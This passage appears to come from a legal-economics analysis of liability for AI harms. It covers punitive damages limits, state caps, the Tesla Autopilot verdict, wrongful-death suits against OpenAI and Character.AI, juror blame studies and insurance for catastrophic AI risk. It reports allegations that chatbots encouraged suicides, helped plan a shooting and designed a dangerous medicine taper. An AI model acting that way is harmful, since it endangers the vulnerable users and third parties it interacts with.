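An award of $13.2 million on top of $1 million is a ratio of 13.2 to 1. The US Supreme Court has held that very high ratios can violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, which protects defendants from arbitrary punishment.

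The US Supreme Court first struck down a punitive award as grossly excessive in *BMW v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore had bought a new car in Alabama without knowing that BMW had repainted it. A jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, apparently because BMW had sold about 1,000 such cars across the country. Alabama's supreme court halved the punitive award, but the Supreme Court held that $2 million, 500 times the loss, was still too much. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct.

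*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) set rough limits on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. An insurer had refused to settle a claim against a Utah couple, leaving them with a judgment far above their policy limit. The couple won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from the insurer. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and said that few ratios much above single digits would be constitutional. If the compensation was already substantial, the limit might be one to one. The Court allowed for exceptions, including cases where the monetary value of non-economic harm is hard to determine.

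*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) concerned an Oregon smoker who died of lung cancer. His widow won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, after her lawyer asked jurors to think of all the other smokers in the state. The Court held that jurors may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the case, and may consider the danger to those people only when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court did not decide whether the award was too large, and Oregon's courts eventually upheld it.

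In *Exxon v. Baker* (2008), which arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Supreme Court cut punitive damages from $2.5 billion to $507.5 million, the same amount as the compensation. It chose a one-to-one ratio partly because the median ratio in studies of verdicts was lower. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, object that a median is no basis for a maximum, because half of all awards lie above it and some of those cases may well deserve more. The decision binds courts only in maritime cases, although judges may follow it in other cases.

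The table shows how a limit of nine to one would affect awards in the $1 million example and for the three New York victims in the elevator example, assuming the company was reckless.

| Victim | Compensation | Ratio needed to reach $14.2 million | Largest total at nine to one | Share of VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million example | $1,000,000 | 13.2 to 1 | $10,000,000 | 70% |
| Mother, 40 | $1,340,000 | 9.6 to 1 | $13,400,000 | 94% |
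| Retired man, 78 | $55,000 | 257 to 1 | $550,000 | 4% |
| Boy, 8 | $15,000 | 946 to 1 | $150,000 | 1% |

The limit restricts awards most where compensation is lowest, and those are the deaths for which awards most need to be raised. Hersch and Viscusi therefore argue that courts should look at the total award rather than the ratio.

A lawyer could defend the $13.2 million award by comparing it with the harm done instead of the compensation paid. If the victim's life was worth $14.2 million, the ratio of award to harm is below one to one. The exception for hard-to-value harms also seems to fit death better than almost any other harm. But to accept this argument, a court would have to treat the VSL as a measure of one person's loss, which most courts refused to do when economists offered hedonic testimony.

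### State caps, and Alabama's exception

Many states set their own tighter limits. The next table applies the caps that Faegre Drinker listed in July 2024 for lawsuits over defective products, assuming compensation of $1 million. For Florida, it uses the ordinary cap, which rises in some cases of deliberate profit-seeking.

| State | Limit on punitive damages | Largest total | Share of VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
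| Washington | Not allowed without a specific statute | $1,000,000 | 7% |
| Virginia | $350,000 | $1,350,000 | 10% |
| Connecticut | Twice the compensation | $3,000,000 | 21% |
| Florida | Three times the compensation | $4,000,000 | 28% |
| West Virginia | Four times the compensation | $5,000,000 | 35% |
| Illinois | No cap, so nine to one under the Constitution | $10,000,000 | 70% |

California has no general cap, but a family's wrongful death claim there can't normally include punitive damages. The estate can seek them in a survival claim, but usually only if the victim lived for at least a short time after the injury. If all three people in the elevator die instantly, their families get no punitive damages even if the company was reckless.

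In Alabama, by contrast, wrongful death damages are entirely punitive, so the jury considers how badly the defendant behaved and how to prevent similar deaths, not what the victim earned. Ordinary carelessness is enough for an award, and the state's cap on punitive damages doesn't apply to wrongful death. Courts also can't calculate a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, because the compensatory damages are zero.

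An Alabama jury could therefore award $14.2 million for the boy, the mother or the retired man. Alabama's rule comes closer than any other state's to Hersch and Viscusi's total, and it avoids the problem their proposal has with carelessness that falls short of recklessness. But Alabama juries don't work from the VSL, and judges still reduce awards they consider excessive. The rule also lacks the proposal's protection for families, so a widow whose husband was killed by a slightly careless company might receive less than the income she has lost.

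### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

These limits are a greater obstacle for Weil than for Hersch and Viscusi. In his drug trial example, the ratio is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the hundred participants would together receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of the $2 billion he wants the company to pay.

In the worked example of his formula, the company has a 10% chance of paying $1.42 billion in punitive damages on top of $50 million in compensation, a ratio of about 28 to 1. A limit of nine to one would reduce the punitive award to $450 million and the expected punitive payment from $142 million to $45 million.

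Without the elasticity weights, the ratio in Weil's formula is the expected uninsurable harm divided by the expected payable harm, so it stays in single digits only if the uninsurable harm is less than ten times the payable harm. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI is uninsurable. The larger the uninsurable harm is relative to the payable harm, the further his awards exceed the Court's limit.

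*Gore* lets courts consider potential harm, which could support larger awards, but *Williams* made clear that it must be harm to the plaintiff. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. Suppose the catastrophe in the worked example would kill one million of the world's eight billion people at random. Each plaintiff's share of the $142 million expected harm would be less than two cents, and the rest would be harm to people outside the case.

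Weil answers that the award makes an AI company pay now for a liability it would otherwise escape. In *Williams*, other smokers could bring their own lawsuits, so the tobacco company risked paying twice for the same injuries. That risk doesn't arise here, because nobody else can sue over a catastrophe that never occurred. The AI company could also use its own experts to challenge the risk estimate at trial.

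This answers the worry about paying twice but not the Court's worry about guesswork. The majority in *Williams* objected that jurors would have to speculate about how many strangers the company had injured and how badly, and jurors applying Weil's formula would have to speculate about injuries that never happened. They could treat the danger as a reason to find the conduct more reprehensible, and so choose a ratio of nine to one instead of two to one. But a court following *Williams* would probably not let them add damages for the catastrophe itself.

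### What a statute could change

A state legislature could remove most of the state-law obstacles. It could let estates claim for the loss of life, as Arkansas did, and tell courts what figure to use. It could also repeal its damages caps and allow punitive damages without proof of recklessness. Congress could replace the one-to-one rule in *Exxon*, because the Court based that rule on maritime law, not the Constitution.

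A legislature cannot repeal the limits in *Gore*, *State Farm* and *Williams* by statute, but it could avoid some of them by not using punitive damages. For a single death, it could set compensation for the lost life at the VSL. The ratio limit doesn't apply to compensation, and with a fixed sum, juries would not have to hear arguments over which studies to trust. England's old award for a lost life was also nearly uniform, but it was far too small to deter anyone. Viscusi would still object that the award gives families insurance the victims would not have bought.

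A civil fine paid to the state would answer that objection. Utah already splits large punitive awards between the injured person and the state. Adding a $13.2 million fine to the $1 million in damages for the death would bring the total up to the VSL without giving the family more than its loss. The Constitution also bars fines that are grossly disproportionate to the offence, but courts don't judge this by comparing the fine with a plaintiff's compensation.

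A legislature could do the same for catastrophic risk by charging the developer in the worked example $142 million when it deploys the system. This would avoid the rule in *Williams*, because no jury would punish anyone on behalf of strangers. But the charge would be much the same as Trout's fee and no longer be tort liability.

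## How often harm from AI systems leads to an award

A fine, a fee or a jury award affects a company's decisions only to the extent that the company expects to pay it. By December 2026, lawsuits over deaths involving AI systems had led to one very large jury verdict, which Tesla was appealing, and several settlements on secret terms. More than 20 such suits against OpenAI were pending. Nobody has counted the deaths that never led to a claim, so any estimate of how likely a company is to pay has to start from what families must prove and how the first cases have gone.

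### What a family has to prove

A family can sue only if it discovers that an AI system played a part in the death and finds a lawyer who will take the case. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they are less likely to take a case when the expected award is small. In the elevator example, the boy's parents could win $15,000 in New York. The lawyer's share, a third of that, would not pay an expert to examine the elevator's software, so the parents might never sue.

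Families who sue usually argue both that the company was careless and that its product was defective. Adam Raine's parents claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They say ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

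But strict product liability covers only products, and it is unclear whether a chatbot is one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the app's design and lack of warnings go ahead. An article on the legal site Mondaq says the judge left open whether the chatbot was a product, while National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she decided it was. The case settled before any higher court ruled on the question.

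AI companies can also argue that the law protects what their systems write. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields websites from most liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects free speech. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. In a related case, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child, and in June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand despite both defences. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner expects the law to remain unsettled until appeal courts rule.

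Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. A chatbot transcript is more evidence than most accidents leave, but it can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence relies on the same conversations as the complaint. The company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

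Suppose 100 people in a large group of users would have killed themselves anyway, and a chatbot's encouragement raises the number to 130. The chatbot caused 30 deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one is 23%. A family with no other evidence would lose, because courts usually require a chance above 50%. A family whose transcript shows the chatbot helping to plan the death has a much better case. The number of payments therefore depends on what the transcripts contain, and could be well below 30.

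### When someone else did the harm

Many deaths involving AI also involve a human decision. Courts have traditionally held that a suicide or another person's crime breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, unless the defendant should have foreseen it. A user's mistake can also break the link. After a Tesla driver crashed into a Texas home and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that he had overridden the Autopilot driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding would make it hard to blame Autopilot for her death.

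Two sets of lawsuits over shootings show how much foreseeability matters. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She has also answered a free speech defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

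In the other case, victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and their families say OpenAI did know. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the company had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the police. Further lawsuits in September alleged that public relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

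If these allegations are true, the Tumbler Ridge families' best evidence came from OpenAI's monitoring. This supports Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages companies from looking for harm. A developer that never checks for dangerous users can defend itself by saying it didn't know about them, unless a court decides that failing to check was careless.

### The verdict against Tesla

A human decision can reduce what the company owes even when it doesn't defeat a claim. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

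In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put the two victims' losses at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay them $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled with them before the trial.

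Tesla's 33% share of the damages for Benavides's death was $19.5 million, so the jury put the full loss at about $59 million, more than four times the $14.2 million VSL. Tesla's share alone was above the VSL, even without counting punitive damages.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia, which also support Tesla, want the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*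 (2026) argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages because the jury blamed the driver more than the company.

The case also shows how much a claim can depend on evidence the defendant holds. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge later penalised Tesla for what she called "willful" violations. A family that couldn't afford such help might have had a much weaker case.

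Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, according to a Reuters headline listed on Horvitz & Levy's *Tesla Ordered to Pay $243 Million in Fatal Autopilot Lawsuit*. If Tesla cared only about the money, it must have expected to pay less than $60 million on average. For example, it might have thought the chance of a $243 million verdict was below one in four.

Most other lawsuits over Tesla's driving software have ended before trial. In September 2026 Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza, who died when his Model S hit a fire engine in California while on Autopilot. The terms are confidential, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (凤凰网, 2026). In June it had settled a case over a pedestrian's death.

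The amounts of Character.AI's settlements, including the one for the death in the *Garcia* case, are not public. A secret settlement can still deter the company that pays it, but other developers can't learn from it what a similar failure would cost them, and the next family doesn't know how much to ask for.

### The lawsuits over chatbot deaths

OpenAI faces most of the lawsuits over chatbot deaths. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases, including the Raines', so that one judge in San Francisco could manage them, according to the National Law Review. The order from the Superior Court of California (2026) paused the cases until that judge was in place. Adam Raine's father had opposed the grouping.

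More families have sued since. In June a mother sued over her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October Charbel Habib sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in Lebanon. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents him, Habib says that ChatGPT led the boy into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for the suicide. That finding could help him answer the defence OpenAI has used against the Raines.

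In another October case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Causation may be easier to prove there than in a suicide case, because doctors can explain what happens when a patient stops taking the drug.

Some victims never used the chatbot. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft after her son killed her and then himself. They allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related lawsuit over the two deaths. He considered only whether it overlapped too much with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role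 won't be halted* (2026).

According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the San Francisco cases were still pending on December 1, 2026, fifteen months after the Raines sued. A late payment can still deter a company that expects it, but developers have been releasing new models without knowing whether courts will hold them responsible for such deaths or how much they might owe.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have an easier task in one respect. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state can prove this without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Any penalties would add to the cost of selling an unsafe chatbot but would not depend on how many people it had killed.

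### How jurors divide the blame

A jury may also want to blame the AI system itself, which can't be a defendant or pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake-kidnapping scam, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

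The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

In the first round, 36% of jurors blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so in 97 of the 389 usable responses. When they could no longer blame the system, the company's share of the blame usually rose by less than the system's former share. In 71 of the 97 responses, jurors moved some of the system's blame to the victim, the user or both. Some of this shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, jurors still gave the victim or user extra blame in 26 of 95 responses, or 27%.

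Three jurors in the manuscript case each first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The table shows how they divided the blame in the second round and what the company would have to pay if the harm were $1 million and the user had no money.

| Victim / company / user | Company owes only its own share | Company and user are jointly liable |
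|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $550,000 | $900,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $470,000 | $880,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $300,000 | $750,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything except her own share from any defendant who was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues want American legislatures to apply this rule to companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

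A third round of the experiment bears on whether jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The researchers explained different liability rules to the jurors and showed them how each split would affect the payments. Few jurors changed their answers enough to trigger or avoid a rule. Explaining joint liability raised the proportion who found the company at fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The jurors also worked alone from short written descriptions, while a real jury hears lawyers argue and discusses the case.

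Under joint liability, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million in compensation, less any credit for McGee's settlement, instead of $43 million. But joint liability can't help the family of a chatbot user who killed himself, because the user is also the victim. Any blame that jurors put on him reduces the award, and in many states his family gets nothing if his share is more than half.

### Laws that would change the odds

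The European Union is about to make some of these claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. If several companies are liable, the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them.

The directive also makes defects and causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation once the claimant shows that it is likely. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the company owes, although the victim's own fault can. This rule would prevent the kind of reduction made in Florida, where a careless driver's share of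 the blame lowered what the manufacturer owed. But national law still determines the damages for a death, so the directive raises the chance of an award more than its size.

American state legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The Rhode Island and New York bills that Weil helped write would hold some developers strictly liable. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, as introduced in 2026, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, provided that they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Such a developer might therefore avoid liability for carelessly causing 500 deaths, though it could still face claims for causing 50.

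A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that divides fault between AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems, but only in discrimination claims.

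### If one death in ten leads to payment

Suppose half of the families affected by a fault discover that an AI system was involved, 40% of those sue, and half of those who sue win or settle. The chance that a death leads to payment is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. These figures are guesses, but 10% is higher than the rate of under 6% that Arlen reports for victims of medical negligence.

With a VSL of $14.2 million, each family that succeeds would have to receive:

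**$14.2 million ÷ 0.10 = $142 million**

The table shows how the required award changes with the chance of payment. It also shows how much of the harm two actual or estimated awards would price: Tesla's $19.5 million share of the compensation for Benavides's death, and the $3.015 million for the eight-year-old California boy in the elevator example. Both calculations assume that families collect in full.

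| Chance that a death leads to payment | Award needed | Share priced by $19.5 million | Share priced by $3.015 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $28.4 million | 69% | 11% |
| 10% | $142 million | 14% | 2% |
| 6% | $237 million | 8% | 1% |
| 1% | $1.42 billion | 1.4% | 0.2% |

If Benavides's estate received half of the $200 million in punitive damages, its total would be $119.5 million, or 84% of the $142 million needed if a death has a 10% chance of leading to an award. But few juries award so much, and Tesla may persuade the appeals court to reduce this award. For the boy's parents to receive $142 million, punitive damages would have to be 46 times their compensation, far above the single-digit ratios that the Supreme Court usually allows.

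The required figure rises further when a jury divides the fault. If the jury finds the company only 33% responsible for a death the company could have prevented by itself, the jury would have to value the death at about $430 million for the company's share to reach $142 million.

Making claims easier to prove would raise a company's expected payments, just as larger awards would. If better access to evidence increased the chance of payment from 10% to 50%, the required award would fall from $142 million to $28.4 million. That is still more than nine times what the boy's parents would receive in California.

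## Mass deaths and the limits of what a company can pay

Making liability easier to prove and awarding larger damages can raise what a company expects to pay, but never above what it has. Most established companies could pay the damages for one death. If an AI system kills thousands of people, the company's wealth limits what it can pay, whatever the courts award.

### The judgment-proof problem

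The economist Steven Shavell worked out how this limit affects incentives. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, summarise his point: a company that can't pay for all the harm it may do will disregard any liability beyond its assets. As a formula:

**Expected payment = chance of the accident × damages or assets, whichever is smaller**

Suppose a start-up with assets of $100 million sells software that runs a chemical plant. Each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the software causes an explosion that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the start-up expects to pay only $100,000 because it can't pay more than its assets. A safeguard that removed the risk for $400,000 a year would be well worth the cost for society, but the start-up has no financial reason to buy it.

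A company can have no incentive to make an accident smaller. Suppose an alarm costing $50,000 a year would give the plant's neighbours time to leave, cutting the harm from an explosion from $1 billion to $200 million. The alarm would prevent $800,000 of expected harm a year, but the start-up would gain nothing from it, because damages of either size would take everything it has.

The risk of ruin can also encourage a company to spend money on safety, because it might otherwise lose that money to its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout's study of insurers, cites the economist T. Randolph Beard for this point. If the chance of a ruinous accident is 50%, a dollar of precaution costs the owners only 50 cents on average. But if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the dollar costs them 99.9 cents, so the effect does almost nothing to help with rare catastrophes.

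### How many deaths a company could pay for

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in May 2026 (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). By November it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Its rival Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's prospectus (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The table divides these sums, and the assets of an imaginary small developer, by $14.2 million. The last column assumes a catastrophe that kills one million people.

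| Resources | Amount | Deaths it would pay for | Share of a $14.2 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's valuation, May 2026 | $852 billion | 60,000 | 6% |
| OpenAI's valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 88,000 | 9% |
| Anthropic's money on hand | $131 billion | 9,200 | 0.9% |
| Small developer | $50 million | 3 | 0.0004% |

The OpenAI figures greatly overstate what the company could pay. A valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, and few would expect large profits from a company whose product had just killed 60,000 people. If the shares lost 90% of their November value, the remaining $125 billion would pay for about 8,800 deaths. Investors can lose interest even without a disaster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI still hadn't completed its fundraising on December 1 and had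 already reduced its target from at least $1.4 trillion because demand was weaker than it expected.

Anthropic's money is easier to hand over, but the company has also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing power.

Courts usually award less than $14.2 million for a death, so in practice the same money would cover awards for more deaths. The company still wouldn't pay for a larger share of the harm, and more of the shortfall would come from low awards instead of bankruptcy.

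### Small developers and open models

Amir and colleagues discuss AI systems that give legal advice. Young companies with little money often run these services and can offer them cheaply to thousands of people. If the software makes the same mistake for everyone, the damages could be many times what the company owns.

The same is true of medical advice. Suppose a start-up with $50 million has 200,000 users, and a fault in its chatbot exposes each of them to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The expected harm is 20 deaths, valued at $284 million, and the company could pay for 18% of it. If it gains ten times as many users before anyone notices the fault, the expected deaths rise to 200, and the company could pay for less than 2% of the harm unless it has also become richer. A hospital that wanted to treat ten times as many patients would need more staff and buildings, and its creditors could sell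 the buildings to recover at least part of what they were owed. A software company may need little more than rented computers, which its creditors could not sell.

When a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the harm the model can cause may bear no relation to the developer's assets. Suppose a research group with $5 million publishes such a model and a million people use copies of it. The group may earn nothing from those users, so its assets don't grow with the danger, and it can't recall the copies if it discovers a fault. Its $5 million is about a third of the value of one life. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would hold such a group strictly liable for five years, but damages for one death would already take everything the group has, so it would have no further financial reason to prevent a thousand deaths.

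Some publishers of open models are rich, so their calculation is closer to OpenAI's. But a rich publisher may be in another country, and an American family would then have to persuade a court there to enforce the damages award.

### Limited liability and bankruptcy

Under limited liability, shareholders normally risk only the money they invested. If a company can't pay its victims in full, the victims can't collect the rest from the shareholders' other property. In 2025 Trout judged xAI, then a separate AI company owned by Elon Musk, considerably less judgment-proof than other start-ups, partly because Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. Musk could have chosen to rescue xAI, but a court would rarely have forced him to.

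A large company can use the same protection by putting a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay anyway, but usually only if it has abused the arrangement, for example by treating the subsidiary's money as its own.

When a company goes bankrupt, its victims compete with its other creditors for what it has. Lenders who hold collateral can take that collateral first. The victims then usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, in proportion to their claims. Suppose a company with $131 billion owes $142 billion for 10,000 deaths and $400 billion to suppliers of computing power, none of whom hold collateral. Each creditor gets about 24 cents on the dollar, so the bereaved families collect about $34 billion of the $142 billion.

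Mass injury claims have exceeded what a company could pay before. Johns-Manville, which made asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and a trust took over its debts to people with asbestos diseases. The trust ran short of money, and since 1995 it has paid most claimants 10% or less of the value of their claims.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

If the theory is right, companies with little to lose should take more risks, and requiring them to carry insurance should reduce that risk-taking. Trout finds strong evidence of both in research on environmental damage, citing two studies.

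In the first, from 1990, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins examined industries in which workers were exposed to hazards that might make them ill years later. As courts became more willing to award damages for these illnesses, companies had a reason to leave the dangerous work to small firms with little money to pay damages. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that this raised the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

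In the second study, Judson Boomhower (2019) examined what happened after Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to carry insurance. The requirement made it harder for them to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

The chemical plant example shows why compulsory insurance could have this effect. If the start-up had to insure for the full $1 billion, its premium would have to cover an expected loss of $1 million a year. The $400,000 safeguard would then pay for itself if the insurer checked it and lowered the premium. The start-up would not choose to buy this cover, because it would be paying to insure against $900 million in damages that nobody could collect from it. A government could instead require the start-up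 to hold more money of its own. Trout reports that economic theory slightly favours this requirement when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and favours insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

The Texas study is good evidence for regulating small AI developers this way, because an insurer can cover an oil well's likely damage. It is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for catastrophes that no insurer could pay for.

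Trout himself came to doubt that the main problem with the leading AI companies is that they couldn't pay the damages they might owe. In 2025 he thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a sudden bill for $20 billion. He thought Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, probably couldn't unless its investors put in more money, and he was unsure about OpenAI. He also doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He thought the race for a huge market influenced them more.

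Anthropic has since become rich enough to pay $20 billion several times over, which strengthens his case for accidents of that size. But he chose $20 billion because it was about the most that insurers could cover. At $14.2 million a life, that sum covers about 1,400 deaths. A million deaths would come to $14.2 trillion, so even companies worth a few trillion dollars would be judgment-proof. His point about the race doesn't reduce this problem, since a company already in a hurry has even less reason for caution if it can't be made to pay.

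### What insurers cover and exclude

AI developers have mostly relied on ordinary business policies. Trout describes three kinds that might pay for harm from AI:

- **Technology errors and omissions** covers professional mistakes, such as an AI agent that gives a customer wrong information.
- **Commercial general liability** covers injuries and damaged property, for instance when a developer's AI agent controls a physical product that hurts someone.
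- **Cyber insurance** covers security failures, and in unusual cases might pay when an AI system creates one.

In 2025, few of these policies mentioned AI, but brokers expected them to cover most AI accidents that had happened by then. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

Insurers have begun to make the wording clearer. ISO, which drafts standard clauses that many American insurers use, now has one that excludes generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August 2026. No insurer offered replacement cover through the regular, state-licensed market. By September, ISO's clause was on thousands of general liability policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), and some businesses may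 not know that they have lost cover.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in an interview that a broad AI exclusion in an insurance policy could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A clinic that uses AI to read scans, write letters and book appointments might find out only after a patient dies whether the death counts as an AI claim.

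Insurance exclusions have opposing effects on AI developers' incentives. A clinic without cover has a strong reason to ask whether the software is safe, but it may also be unable to pay the patient's family.

Little is publicly known about how much insurance AI developers have. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 21 deaths. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright lawsuit, and that the company has given some indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses) with no upper limit. After a disaster, those parties could claim the same money as the victims.

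Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for any single error. If one error leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit is $5 million per claim, the insurer may pay only $5 million for all 50 combined.

### When every customer has the same accident

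Insurers can promise much more than they could pay at once. Trout estimates that American property and casualty insurers, which cover most risks other than life and health, have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion. Their surplus, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay out, is about $1.1 trillion. They can do this because losses such as house fires are usually unrelated, so the claims rarely come due all at once.

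Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 clinics, and each has a 1% chance this year of a claim for $1 million. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims and will almost never see more than 130, so it can safely operate with about $130 million. Now suppose all the clinics use the same AI model to read scans, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that an update makes it miss tumours everywhere. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

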